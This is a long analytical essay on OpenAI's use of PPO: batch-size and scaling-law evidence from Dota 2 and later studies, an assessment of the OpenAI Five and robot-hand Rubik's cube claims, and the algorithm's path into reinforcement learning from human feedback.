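Agents reach a rating of 175 early in training, and the benefit of a larger batch grew as they improved, so Berner and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive about most of the training time. They also used one learning rate for every batch size, because tuning each one separately would have cost too much. This could have biased the result in either direction. Rerun started with the same rate, so it may have suited the large batch better than the small ones, in which case the true speedup is below 2.5. If the rate was too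 low for the large batch, the true speedup is higher.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked with the Dota team on a way to estimate the largest useful batch from the gradients themselves. Each sample gives its own estimate of how to change the parameters, and these estimates disagree. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise. The *gradient noise scale* compares the noise in a single sample with the size of the true gradient:

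$$B_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of single-sample estimates, summed over all parameters.

Suppose there is only one parameter, its true gradient is 1, and an estimate from a single sample is typically off by 1,000. The noise scale is 1,000² / 1², or one million. Averaging a batch of 10,000 samples leaves an error of about 10, so the update is mostly noise. With a batch of one million, the error is about 1, which is as large as the gradient. A batch of 100 million reduces the error to only 0.1, but that small improvement requires a hundred times as much data.

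The theory turns this into a trade-off between the number of gradient steps S and the amount of data E needed to reach a given level of performance:

$$\frac{S}{S_{\min}} = 1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}, \qquad \frac{E}{E_{\min}} = 1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}$$

B is the batch size and B_crit is the *critical batch size*, which should be close to the noise scale:

| Batch size | Gradient steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
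|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch size saves a lot of training time for little extra data until the batch reaches the critical size, beyond which almost all the extra data is wasted.

McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with the critical batch size on tasks including image recognition, language modelling and Atari games. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, over a range from 20 samples to many thousands. Five-player Dota had the largest noise scale, at least 10 million, perhaps because its situations are so varied. The researchers did not test the theory on five-player Dota, because the series of runs needed to find its critical batch size would have taken too much compute. They instead plotted the batch size that the Dota team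 was already using as a lower bound.

The later experiment by Berner and colleagues allows a rough check. Under the formula above, a speedup of 2.5 from a batch eight times as large implies a critical size of about 270,000 timesteps, or 1.3 million observations if each hero's view counts separately. Both figures are far below 10 million. The most likely reason is that the experiment covered only the first week of training. The critical size typically grows tenfold or more during training, because the true gradient shrinks once the agent has corrected its most obvious mistakes. The untuned learning rate could also have distorted the estimate, since the theory assumes a good learning rate for each batch size.

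If growth is the explanation, Rerun's batch was wasteful early on and much more efficient later, so starting with a smaller batch and enlarging it during training would have saved compute.

Large batches worked better in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues normally used 64,000 chunks of ten timesteps each, or 640,000 timesteps. With this batch size, agents reached ramp defence, the fourth phase, after 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames. Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks hardly changed the number of games they needed but made training much slower.

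With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never converged. The noise-scale theory doesn't predict this, since under it small batches should train slowly but need less data. One possible explanation is that a learning rate that worked for large batches was too high for smaller, noisier ones. Or the later strategies may depend on rare successes that a small batch seldom contains.

### Did scale help, and was PPO the best way to use it?

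OpenAI's success does not show that PPO was the best algorithm for these tasks, because more compute could help, and PPO could work at that scale, even if another algorithm were better.

More compute clearly helped. Larger batches sped up learning in both Dota 2 and hide-and-seek, and OpenAI Five kept improving over most of its ten months of training. The robot hand's best policies had also trained for months, although other parts of that system changed too. But total compute was a poor predictor of skill, since Rerun beat OpenAI Five with a fifth as much. Berner and colleagues concluded that early in training, the quality of the data mattered even more than the amount of compute. Programming mistakes mattered too. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the version that beat amateur teams had several serious bugs, one of which gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25.

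The projects also provide good evidence that PPO stays stable at this scale, at least with fresh data. OpenAI Five trained on batches of up to three million timesteps, but people supervised it closely, adjusted its settings and undid changes that failed. Rerun is better evidence because it went from random play to beyond OpenAI Five's level on a simple schedule that changed only four settings. However, it was a single run, and its settings came from OpenAI Five's training.

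None of the projects tested whether PPO was the best choice. A fair comparison would have required tuning several algorithms and training each at roughly Rerun's scale.

The closest comparison is with AlphaStar, which DeepMind developed at the same time to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Berner and colleagues list it among the projects that matched or slightly exceeded their own scale. Both systems used an LSTM, a policy and a critic, but they differed in other ways:

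| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents in training | Current and past versions of itself | A league of agents, trained to beat particular groups of other agents |
| Decisions such as what to buy or build | Hand-written rules | Learned with guidance from statistics of human games |
| Critic's information | The same as the policy's | The full state of the game |

AlphaStar reached professional level, so OpenAI's design was not the only one that worked at this scale. The games and designs differ in too many ways to say which approach was more efficient. OpenAI had already given the critic full information in the robot hand and hide-and-seek projects, and Berner and colleagues thought this was worth trying in Dota.

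### From single successes to scaling laws

A more systematic way to study scale is to train many small agents and look for a formula, called a *scaling law*, that predicts how larger ones will perform. Language models suit this approach because their prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases, but game scores often don't change smoothly. In the shooting game StarPilot, for example, an agent has to learn to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10 points, but needs little more skill to score 15 or 20.

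Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's *intrinsic performance* is the least compute with which any model in the same family reaches its score. They trained agents with PPO or a close relative on several tasks, including one-on-one Dota 2, and found that

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,s}} = \left(\frac{k_1}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{k_2}{E}\right)^{q}$$

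where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the task. Either term can hold the agent back. Once a small network becomes the bottleneck, more experience barely helps, and the same is true of a large network with too little experience.

The law also gives the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training. For one-on-one Dota, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.76. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 5.8 times as large and train on about 1.7 times as much play. For language models, careful measurements give a power of about 0.5, so the network and its training data should each grow about 3.2 times. Hilton and colleagues warn against trusting their exact exponents, partly because they did not tune a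 separate learning-rate schedule for each budget. They think the true value could be 0.5 in every domain.

One of their experiments is directly relevant to OpenAI's claim about long horizons. The agent had to label handwritten digits, and each reward depended only on the latest label. The researchers made the algorithm spread credit for each reward over earlier actions as well, across a horizon of length h that they controlled. The data needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly as a + bh, a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. In this task, a longer horizon required more data but not a different algorithm. However, the agent's actions didn't affect which digit came next, and it didn't need to explore, so the result provides little evidence about tasks where the hard part is discovering a long sequence of useful actions.

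Hilton and colleagues also estimated from their fitted curve that even an infinitely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much practice at one-on-one Dota as a human. They call this estimate crude, and people also start with useful knowledge from outside the game. At higher skill levels, TrueSkill ratings began to fall below the fitted law, possibly because this family of models was approaching a limit, so extending the law to OpenAI Five's level of play is risky.

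### Testing the predictions

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted their laws to small runs and tested them on larger ones, because a formula that fits old results may still predict new ones badly. They used A2C, a policy-gradient method that is simpler than PPO but also has a critic, on StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game. To get a smoother measure than the score, they compared pairs of agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess.

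The laws predicted good settings for runs with ten times the compute. With each tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in StarPilot and 1.8 in Craftax, while the best learning rate stayed nearly constant. This fits the idea that longer training makes larger batches worthwhile. At 100 times the compute, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the win rate. The resulting Craftax agent still scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result, though it used 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

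Craftax also broke the pattern at one point. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ calculations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to find the dungeon, which was more rewarding. A small network could reuse its capacity for the new skill, and it had seen more of the game for the same compute. Because such effects depend on the game's rewards, Zheng and colleagues doubt one scaling law applies to every environment. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, less than a thousandth of Rerun's optimization compute, so nobody has tested these laws at the scale of OpenAI's Dota agents.

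For language models, researchers have tested predictions in much larger runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted the share of correct answers R to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

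C is compute, R₀ is the starting performance and A is the ceiling. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. When B is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

This made it possible to ask which method would be best at large scale without training every one to the end. Methods had different performance ceilings, and some that led early fell behind later. Similarly, models trained with larger batches learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. Early progress is therefore an unreliable guide to performance at scale, though it was the Dota team's stated reason for choosing PPO.

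Khatri and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods can depend on the rest of the system. In early tests, a loss called CISPO, which limits each word's weight but keeps its gradient, had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, whose clipping resembles PPO's. But when they used DAPO's loss in their final system, the ceiling was about the same and training was only somewhat less efficient. Calculating word probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one early test, but made little difference to the same model in the final system. A comparison of PPO with other algorithms in Dota could have been just as sensitive to such details.

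Researchers don't yet agree on the shape of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flat upper part of the S usually appears only after far more training than most groups can afford. Several recent studies therefore use a simpler law, in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The simpler law can't hold forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but both laws fitted the training data almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were highly reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were less consistent for coding and planning, where training was noisier.

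## Did the demonstrations prove what OpenAI claimed?

OpenAI's best-known claims invited comparison with people, whereas studies of scale compare agents with other agents. Berner and colleagues wrote that the victory over OG showed that self-play can reach "superhuman performance on a difficult task". The robot hand team announced that it had trained neural networks to solve a Rubik's cube. How far each claim holds depends on the conditions in which the system performed.

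### A smaller version of Dota 2

Professionals normally choose from 117 heroes, but in the match against OpenAI Five both sides chose from 17. Berner and colleagues also removed three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon) and a pickup called the Illusion Rune, all of which let a player temporarily control several units at once, to avoid the engineering work of letting the agent do the same.

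The restrictions had been much tighter a year earlier. In June 2018, the agent's games had no Roshan and no wards, which are items that reveal part of the map. OpenAI acknowledged that both are central to professional play. It also wrote that the limited choice of heroes made the game very different from the one professionals play, though less different from an ordinary public match. The list of games published by Berner and colleagues shows how the conditions changed:

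| Date | Opponents | How the teams got their heroes | Couriers per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff, audience members | Same heroes on both sides, none able to turn invisible | Several |
| Early August 2018 | Commentators, Team Secret | Draft, except one line-up chosen by the audience | Several |
| Late August 2018 | paiN Gaming, Chinese star players | Line-ups fixed in advance | One |
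| October 2018 | Team Lithium | Two fixed line-ups, one draft | One |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | One fixed line-up, one draft, two games with the same heroes on both sides | One |
| February 2019 | Alliance | Two drafts, one "reverse" draft | One |
| April 2019 | OG | Draft | One |

By the match against OG, the main remaining differences from professional play were the hero pool and the missing items. Would the agent have coped with more heroes? Berner and colleagues trained small agents with pools of different sizes and found that 80 heroes gave a speedup of about 0.8 compared with 17. They concluded that Rerun could have reached a similar level with 80 heroes in about 20% more time. (A speedup of 0.8 actually means 25% more.)

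This is encouraging but weak evidence about the full game. The experiment covered only early training, and the team tested every agent with the same five heroes. It therefore measured how much the extra heroes slowed learning with those five, but not how well the agent played the other 75. With 80 heroes, an agent practises each one only about a fifth as often.

OpenAI would also have needed a different drafting method for 117 heroes. With 17 heroes, it calculated a win probability in advance for all 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups. With 117, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and calculating them all at a million per second would take about 700 years. Berner and colleagues thought they could probably train a separate agent to draft, but they didn't need one for 17 heroes.

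The small hero pool may have helped OpenAI Five before its first game against OG began. The agent initially estimated its chance of winning at 52.8%. The estimate rose to 65.1% after OG's first choice of hero, and rose further after OG's second and third choices. These figures come from games in which the agent played both sides, so they may not apply to a human team. If they are roughly right, OG's choices considerably reduced its chance of winning. OG's players had learned to draft from the full list of heroes, whereas the agent had trained only on the restricted game.

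The hand-written scripts for purchases and the courier weaken the claim about learning, because people supplied sensible purchases that the agent would otherwise have had to discover. If anything, the scripts probably made the match fairer to OG, since its players, unlike OpenAI Five, could change their purchases to suit the game. Berner and colleagues believed the agent would play better without the scripts, but saw no reason to remove them once it had reached its goal.

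### Information and reaction time

OpenAI Five received all its information at once, while human players have to click around the screen to collect it. Its inputs included the exact direction and distance to every visible unit on its list, which people have to judge by eye.

Berner and colleagues acknowledged the difference but did not think it biased the comparison much. They pointed out that people can see a few things the agent couldn't. For example, until shortly before OpenAI's June 2018 post, the agent's inputs didn't include the areas where one hero's projectiles fall. The agent learned to leave these areas when its health started falling, but not to avoid entering them. This is a reasonable reply about which information the agent received, but it doesn't address the advantage of receiving it all at once. Testing that would have required games in which the agent could look at only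 one part of the map at a time, and the team reported none.

An entry in the project's log casts some doubt on the earliest matches. On 18 August 2018, the team removed what it called "cheating" observations from the agent's inputs. Berner and colleagues don't say what they were. The removal came after the games against the commentators and Team Secret, but before The International and all the later wins, including those over OG.

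Reaction time was a weaker objection in 2019 than in 2018. OpenAI Five probably still had a real advantage, but a much smaller one. The solo bot reacted in 67 milliseconds and the June 2018 team in 80, far faster than any person. The final version took between 167 and 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. Berner and colleagues put the typical human visual reaction time at 250 milliseconds, but add that people probably take longer during a game of Dota. The human figure comes from simple laboratory tests, whereas a player in a crowded fight first has to notice what matters and then choose a response. The agent didn't slow down when more was happening, and all five heroes reacted equally fast.

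The number of actions seems less important. The June 2018 agent averaged 150 to 170 actions per minute, well below the 450 its design allowed. The final agent could also choose the exact frame on which to act, but it never learned to use this ability.

### Strategy or superior execution?

If OpenAI Five won mainly through fast and exact control, its victories would show less about planning than OpenAI suggested. The best evidence against this explanation comes from William Lee, a professional commentator known as Blitz, who watched an early version of the agent, from June 2018, and rated its last-hitting as about average for Dota players. Last-hitting means striking the final blow on a creep to collect its gold, and it depends heavily on timing. The agent was already beating strong amateur teams, so it must have been making up for this weakness elsewhere.

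Blitz thought it did so through teamwork. He said the agent felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". It often gave up its own easiest lane to defend to take control of the enemy's, a tactic that professionals had adopted only a few years before. Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of play, when a professional team explained it to him. He also advised the project, so he was not a fully independent judge, and the agent he described still reacted in 80 milliseconds.

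Berner and colleagues describe habits of both kinds in the final agent. Its strategic choices included moving heroes between areas of the map much more often than people do and using powerful spells as soon as they were useful, where people tend to save them. It was also very good at deciding when a badly wounded hero could still risk attacking, which takes judgement but is much easier with exact knowledge of every unit's health and distance.

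The agent also had weaknesses in execution. It rated Earthshaker, a hero that people value, as a weak choice. Berner and colleagues traced this to the agent's trouble with the geometry of the hero's spell that creates a long barrier on the ground.

Together, these observations make pure execution an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much each part contributed. The obvious test would have been to give the final agent slower reactions or less exact information and see how many games it still won, but Berner and colleagues did not report one.

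### How much do the wins prove?

Two wins over OG are weak statistical evidence, since a team only as good as OG would win both games a quarter of the time. The 12 straight wins over professional teams from October 2018 are much stronger evidence, but a team with a 78% chance of winning each game would still win 12 in a row about one time in 20.

Opponents also had little time to study the agent. None of the professional teams on OpenAI's list played it more than four times. The games against Team Secret in August 2018 suggest that practice could help. Team Secret lost the first in 17 minutes, then won the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. This fits what Berner and colleagues wrote about the agent at the time, that it won quickly if it got an early advantage but couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later opponents didn't turn a series around like this. OG, for example, lost its second game faster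 than its first.

OpenAI responded to this objection with OpenAI Five Arena, which gave the public four days to look for weaknesses. The agent won 99.4% of the games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that human teams abandoned.

Counting abandoned games as wins is mostly fair, because people often quit when they were losing, and some quit immediately after a bad draft. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that a few probably quit for technical or personal reasons. Even if human teams would have won 5% of the abandoned games, the agent's win rate would still have been 97.3%.

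A more serious limitation is that the participants were members of the public who chose to take part, so the win rate is weak evidence of how the agent would do against well-prepared professionals. The 3,193 teams also had little practice against it, playing an average of 2.3 games each. Berner and colleagues wrote in one passage that the agent defeated 99.4% of human players, but that figure is the share of games it won, and 99.1% of teams never beat it.

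The event was meant to test whether people could exploit the agent consistently, and the agent's 42 losses could have answered that. Berner and colleagues report that 29 teams beat the agent, but not how they won or how many games each team won. If every team won at least once, a single team could have won as many as 14 games, which would suggest a repeatable weakness. The published totals are also consistent with one or two wins per team, which would look more like teams having good days.

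The evidence therefore supports the claim of superhuman play in the restricted game, at least against opponents with little practice. Nobody has tested that claim in the full version of Dota 2 that professionals play.

### Did the hand "solve" the cube?

The dispute over the Rubik's cube began within days of OpenAI's announcement on 15 October 2019. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, called the announcement misleading and posted a list of objections on Twitter. According to *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, in Design News, his main criticism was that OpenAI had used an existing algorithm to solve the puzzle. The networks had learned only to carry out the moves. Marcus called the work itself impressive, but would have preferred a title such as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

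Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he was surprised and saddened by the "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war*. Exxact, which sells computers for deep learning, defended OpenAI on its blog. It noted that both the paper and the announcement prominently mentioned the solver, Kociemba's algorithm. It also counted three of Marcus's seven criticisms as versions of this point, and wrote that another group had used the same language for a smaller cube in simulation.

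The defenders were right that OpenAI had disclosed the solver. In the paper, Akkaya and colleagues wrote that the key problem was "sensing and control", not finding the sequence of moves. OpenAI also named Kociemba's algorithm in the main text of the announcement and in a footnote. But the announcement's first sentence described "a pair of neural networks" trained to solve the cube. One moved the hand and the other estimated the cube's position, so neither solved the puzzle in the usual sense. Further down, OpenAI again wrote of a network that "learns to solve Rubik's Cube". Someone who read only the title and opening could easily have misunderstood what the system did, though a careful reader would have understood it.

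Many people probably read no further than that. Boykis, a newsletter writer, recalled sharing one of OpenAI's launch tweets after a "two-second glance". Liang and Kurenkov pointed out in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that several news articles appeared on the day of the announcement, because OpenAI tended to show its work to journalists before most researchers could see it. One article claimed that the robot approached new tasks "much like a human would". The full headline of MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* credited the hand with both solving the cube and devising the training method.

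### Success rates and other differences in wording

Other differences between the paper and the announcement matter more than the word "solving", because readers had no easy way to notice them:

| Subject | Paper | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Success on half and full scrambles | 60% and 20% with the sensor cube, 20% and 0% with cameras alone | 60% and 20%, without saying which cube |
| Disturbances such as a glove or tied fingers | The hand still managed "multiple" turns and flips, and the team did not measure how well | The hand managed "most" turns and flips |
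| Accuracy of the simulator | Modelling the hand more accurately improved results | ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world" |

The sensor cube made a large difference. The team started with a commercial cube that could register only complete quarter turns and rebuilt its insides to measure angles in steps of about 5 degrees. In tests, the rebuilt cube's readings were wrong by about 6 degrees on average, while the camera network's estimate for the top face was off by 14 to 16 degrees. These errors matter because a face only slightly out of line can block its neighbours. Each setup had ten trials, and the hand never fully solved the cube with cameras alone. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, so the hand may well have been able to do it, but the published tests don't show it.

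The modified stickers were a minor aid compared with the sensors, and OpenAI openly described them as the only change to the regular cube. The team had tried a vision network with memory, which might have tracked the faces of an ordinary cube over time, but Akkaya and colleagues reported that it was too hard to train well enough in the time available.

The announcement also made the task sound easier than it was. OpenAI reported that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time for a "maximally difficult" scramble. The 60% applied to a half-scrambled cube that needed 15 quarter turns. For the full scramble, the solver's solution took 26 quarter turns, as many as the worst possible position requires. But the team had drawn that scramble at random with the official competition software, and only about three positions of the cube require 26, so it almost certainly had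 a shorter solution that the solver didn't search for. The 20% rate is therefore the better guide to how the hand would do with an ordinary, well-mixed cube.

In the announcement, Akkaya and colleagues wrote that solving a cube one-handed is hard even for humans and that children need several years to gain the dexterity. TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik’s Cube* (2019) objected that this comparison implied the robot hand had human or near-human dexterity. A child who can handle a cube can also use the same hand for many other things, and TechTalks asked how long the robot would need to learn another skill, such as rolling a pair of meditation balls.

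The published results don't show whether the robot hand could learn a new task quickly. OpenAI trained separate policies for the block and the cube, and the cube policy alone needed about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand did cope well with changes to a task it had already learned, which is a real achievement for a robot. OpenAI's statement that the work "lays the foundation for general-purpose robots" was a hope about future research.

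### The end of the robotics team

In July 2021, news broke that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, said a shortage of data had held the work back, while other fields offered plenty of data and faster progress. By early 2025, OpenAI was recruiting for robotics again.

Zaremba's explanation suggests that the hand project lacked varied training data, although its closure is sometimes taken as a sign that the method had failed. The project could generate as much simulated experience as its computers allowed, but each new object needed its own simulated model, and the Rubik's cube alone had 26 moving parts to build and connect. Text for training language models already existed in enormous amounts and covered almost every subject. This gave a company that wanted general abilities a good reason to move researchers elsewhere, even if the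 robot hand was still improving. Training in simulation also continued outside OpenAI, and Handa and colleagues published their cheaper version of the block task in 2022, after the team had closed.

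## How did PPO pass from games and robots to human feedback at OpenAI?

OpenAI kept using PPO after it stopped work on the robot hand. Its researchers had trained language models with PPO in two published projects by July 2021, when news broke that the robotics team had closed. In 2022 they used it to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. The reward in these projects came from human judgements instead of a game or simulator. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

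By July 2017, before any of the big victories, PPO was already OpenAI's default algorithm, and anyone there could use a tested version of it. The published evidence gives more support to this as the reason the language researchers adopted PPO than to the idea that Dota 2 and the robot hand persuaded them.

### Human feedback before PPO

The human-feedback work started with other algorithms. In June 2017, a month before the PPO paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the real reward for their task. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices:

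$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If the totals are equal, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's total is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. The agent then learned to maximize the predicted reward, while people kept comparing new clips and the reward model kept learning from their answers.

Christiano and colleagues used A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, for Atari games and TRPO, PPO's direct predecessor, for simulated robots. They wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm could work in principle, but they preferred policy-gradient methods because the reward model kept changing during training and these methods had already worked on such problems.

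With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 comparisons the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run.

The PPO paper wasn't out yet, so PPO's absence from this paper is weak evidence of what the researchers thought of the algorithm. But the paper shows that learning from human preferences didn't depend on PPO.

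### From video clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. The language model was the policy, and each action was choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word. People read four continuations of a text and picked the best, and a reward model learned from their choices. To keep the text sensible, the researchers subtracted a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grew as the model's probabilities moved further from the original model's.

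This was the first of the four human-feedback papers to use PPO. It used PPO2, a version for GPUs from OpenAI Baselines, the company's public collection of reinforcement learning programs. Ziegler and colleagues left most of its settings at their defaults. Their description of the method doesn't explain why they chose PPO.

5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue stories in a given style. People preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time when they wanted cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. Summarization worked less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The model learned mostly to copy, taking 98% of the sentences in its news summaries directly from the source. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time on news and 96% on Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences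 as a quick way to check accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested PPO itself by replacing the human judgements with a known, artificial reward. This let them estimate the best score any policy could reach without moving further from the original model. After two million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, PPO was well short of that score. Longer training closed most of the gap. PPO was therefore good enough for the job, but the test didn't include other algorithms, which might have been faster.

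The experiments were tiny compared with Dota 2. They used two million continuations of 24 tokens each, or 48 million tokens. Counting each token as one timestep, Rerun's optimizers processed that much experience in less than two minutes, although GPT-2 was a larger network and needed more computation per step. Mei and colleagues later complained that OpenAI's published PPO code suited only small experiments, but fine-tuning a language model in 2019 was small enough for it.

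### Summaries and instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models and took much more care over the labels. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked how often they agreed with the researchers. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

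Some of this gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about 5 percentage points, too little to change the conclusion.

Stiennon and colleagues described their approach as similar to that of Ziegler and colleagues and used PPO again. They cited the PPO paper without discussing alternatives, and their methods section doesn't name the code they used. The original case for policy-gradient methods was weaker by then, because the reward model no longer changed while the agent trained, as it had in 2017. In 2020, the team collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between rounds, so the reward stayed the same throughout each PPO run. The researchers seem to have carried PPO over from the earlier work rather than reconsidered the choice.

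The summarization project still used much less computing than Dota. Training its largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning. Rerun, with 1,024 GPUs, used that many GPU-days every seven and a half hours, though the two projects may have used different kinds of GPU.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask GPT-3 to write. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

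1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts.
3. PPO trained the model from step 1 to score well with the reward model, on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human answers or rankings.

Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison includes the effect of imitating good answers in step 1. To measure what the later steps added, Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only through step 1, and labelers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. That result reflects the reward model and PPO together, so it doesn't show how well another algorithm would have done with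 the same reward model.

By then, Ouyang and colleagues explained their use of PPO only with the phrase "once again following" Stiennon and colleagues. They evidently didn't think PPO was essential, since they suggested trying *expert iteration*, in which a model searches for better answers and then learns to imitate them, or simply imitating the answers people preferred.

The main descriptions of the four projects give this picture:

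| Year | Task | Algorithm | Code | Reason given for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Atari games and simulated robots | A2C and TRPO | Written in TensorFlow | Policy gradients cope with a changing reward |
| 2019 | Continuing and summarizing text | PPO | PPO2 from OpenAI Baselines | None |
| 2020 | Summarizing Reddit posts | PPO | Not named | None, but follows the 2019 method |
| 2022 | Following instructions | PPO | Not named | None, but follows the 2020 method |

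So if Dota 2 influenced the choice of PPO, it probably did so before the 2019 paper. After that, each team mostly followed what the previous team had done.

### Did Dota 2 lead to the choice?

The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI originally developed PPO for Dota 2. An ICLR Blog Track history of the PPO code dates the first public version to 20 July 2017, three weeks before the solo bot beat Dendi and almost a year before OpenAI introduced its five-player team.

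When it announced the code, OpenAI wrote that PPO balanced ease of implementation, ease of tuning and efficient use of data. It supported this with results from simulated robots and Atari games. Work on the solo Dota bot had begun by March 2017, so early Dota results may have helped PPO's reputation inside the company, but OpenAI did not include them in its public case for PPO.

The author lists also suggest that PPO did not reach human feedback through the Dota project. Berner and colleagues' Dota 2 paper had 25 authors, none of whom co-wrote any of the four human-feedback papers. The three of those papers that used PPO each had one of its inventors as an author: Alec Radford in 2019 and 2020, and John Schulman in 2022. The robot hand project overlaps slightly more, since Alex Ray and Peter Welinder worked on both the 2018 hand paper and InstructGPT.

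Members of the Dota team appear more often in the acknowledgements. Stiennon and colleagues thanked Chris Hesse and Christopher Berner for help with computing infrastructure and Scott Gray for writing fast GPU code. Ouyang and colleagues thanked Hesse, Brooke Chan, Michael Petrov and Greg Brockman for work on the infrastructure used to train and run the models. Engineers who had worked on Dota therefore helped make the language projects possible through general work on machines and software, but neither list mentions the choice of algorithm.

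Shared names can also mislead. Ziegler and colleagues thanked a Shariq Hashme, whose name is also on the Dota paper, for collecting data at Scale AI, the company that supplied their labelers.

The code is the most direct evidence. Ziegler and colleagues reported using PPO2 from Baselines, whereas the Dota and robot hand teams ran PPO on Rapid. The two systems had some developers in common, since Hesse and Szymon Sidor are credited on both Baselines and the Dota paper, and the two versions of PPO may have shared some early code. But the language researchers got theirs from Baselines, a public collection that existed before Dota's successes. The methods sections from the 2020 and 2022 projects don't name the code they used, so either project could have switched to software with closer ties to Rapid.

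### Simpler explanations

Having a tested program matters a lot in reinforcement learning because, as OpenAI warned in its 2017 announcement, the algorithms have many moving parts and are hard to debug. One night, a mistake in the code written by Ziegler and colleagues reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The reversed penalty kept the model's text fluent, while the reversed reward trained it to get the lowest ratings. Labelers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, and the researchers discovered this only when they woke up. It made sense to use an optimizer that others had already debugged, since so much could go wrong in the new parts of the system.

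OpenAI's Baselines library included TRPO and ACER as well as PPO, so ready-made code can't fully explain why OpenAI used PPO for human feedback. PPO was also the company's default, and it had a GPU version that OpenAI said ran about three times as fast on Atari as its earlier PPO code.

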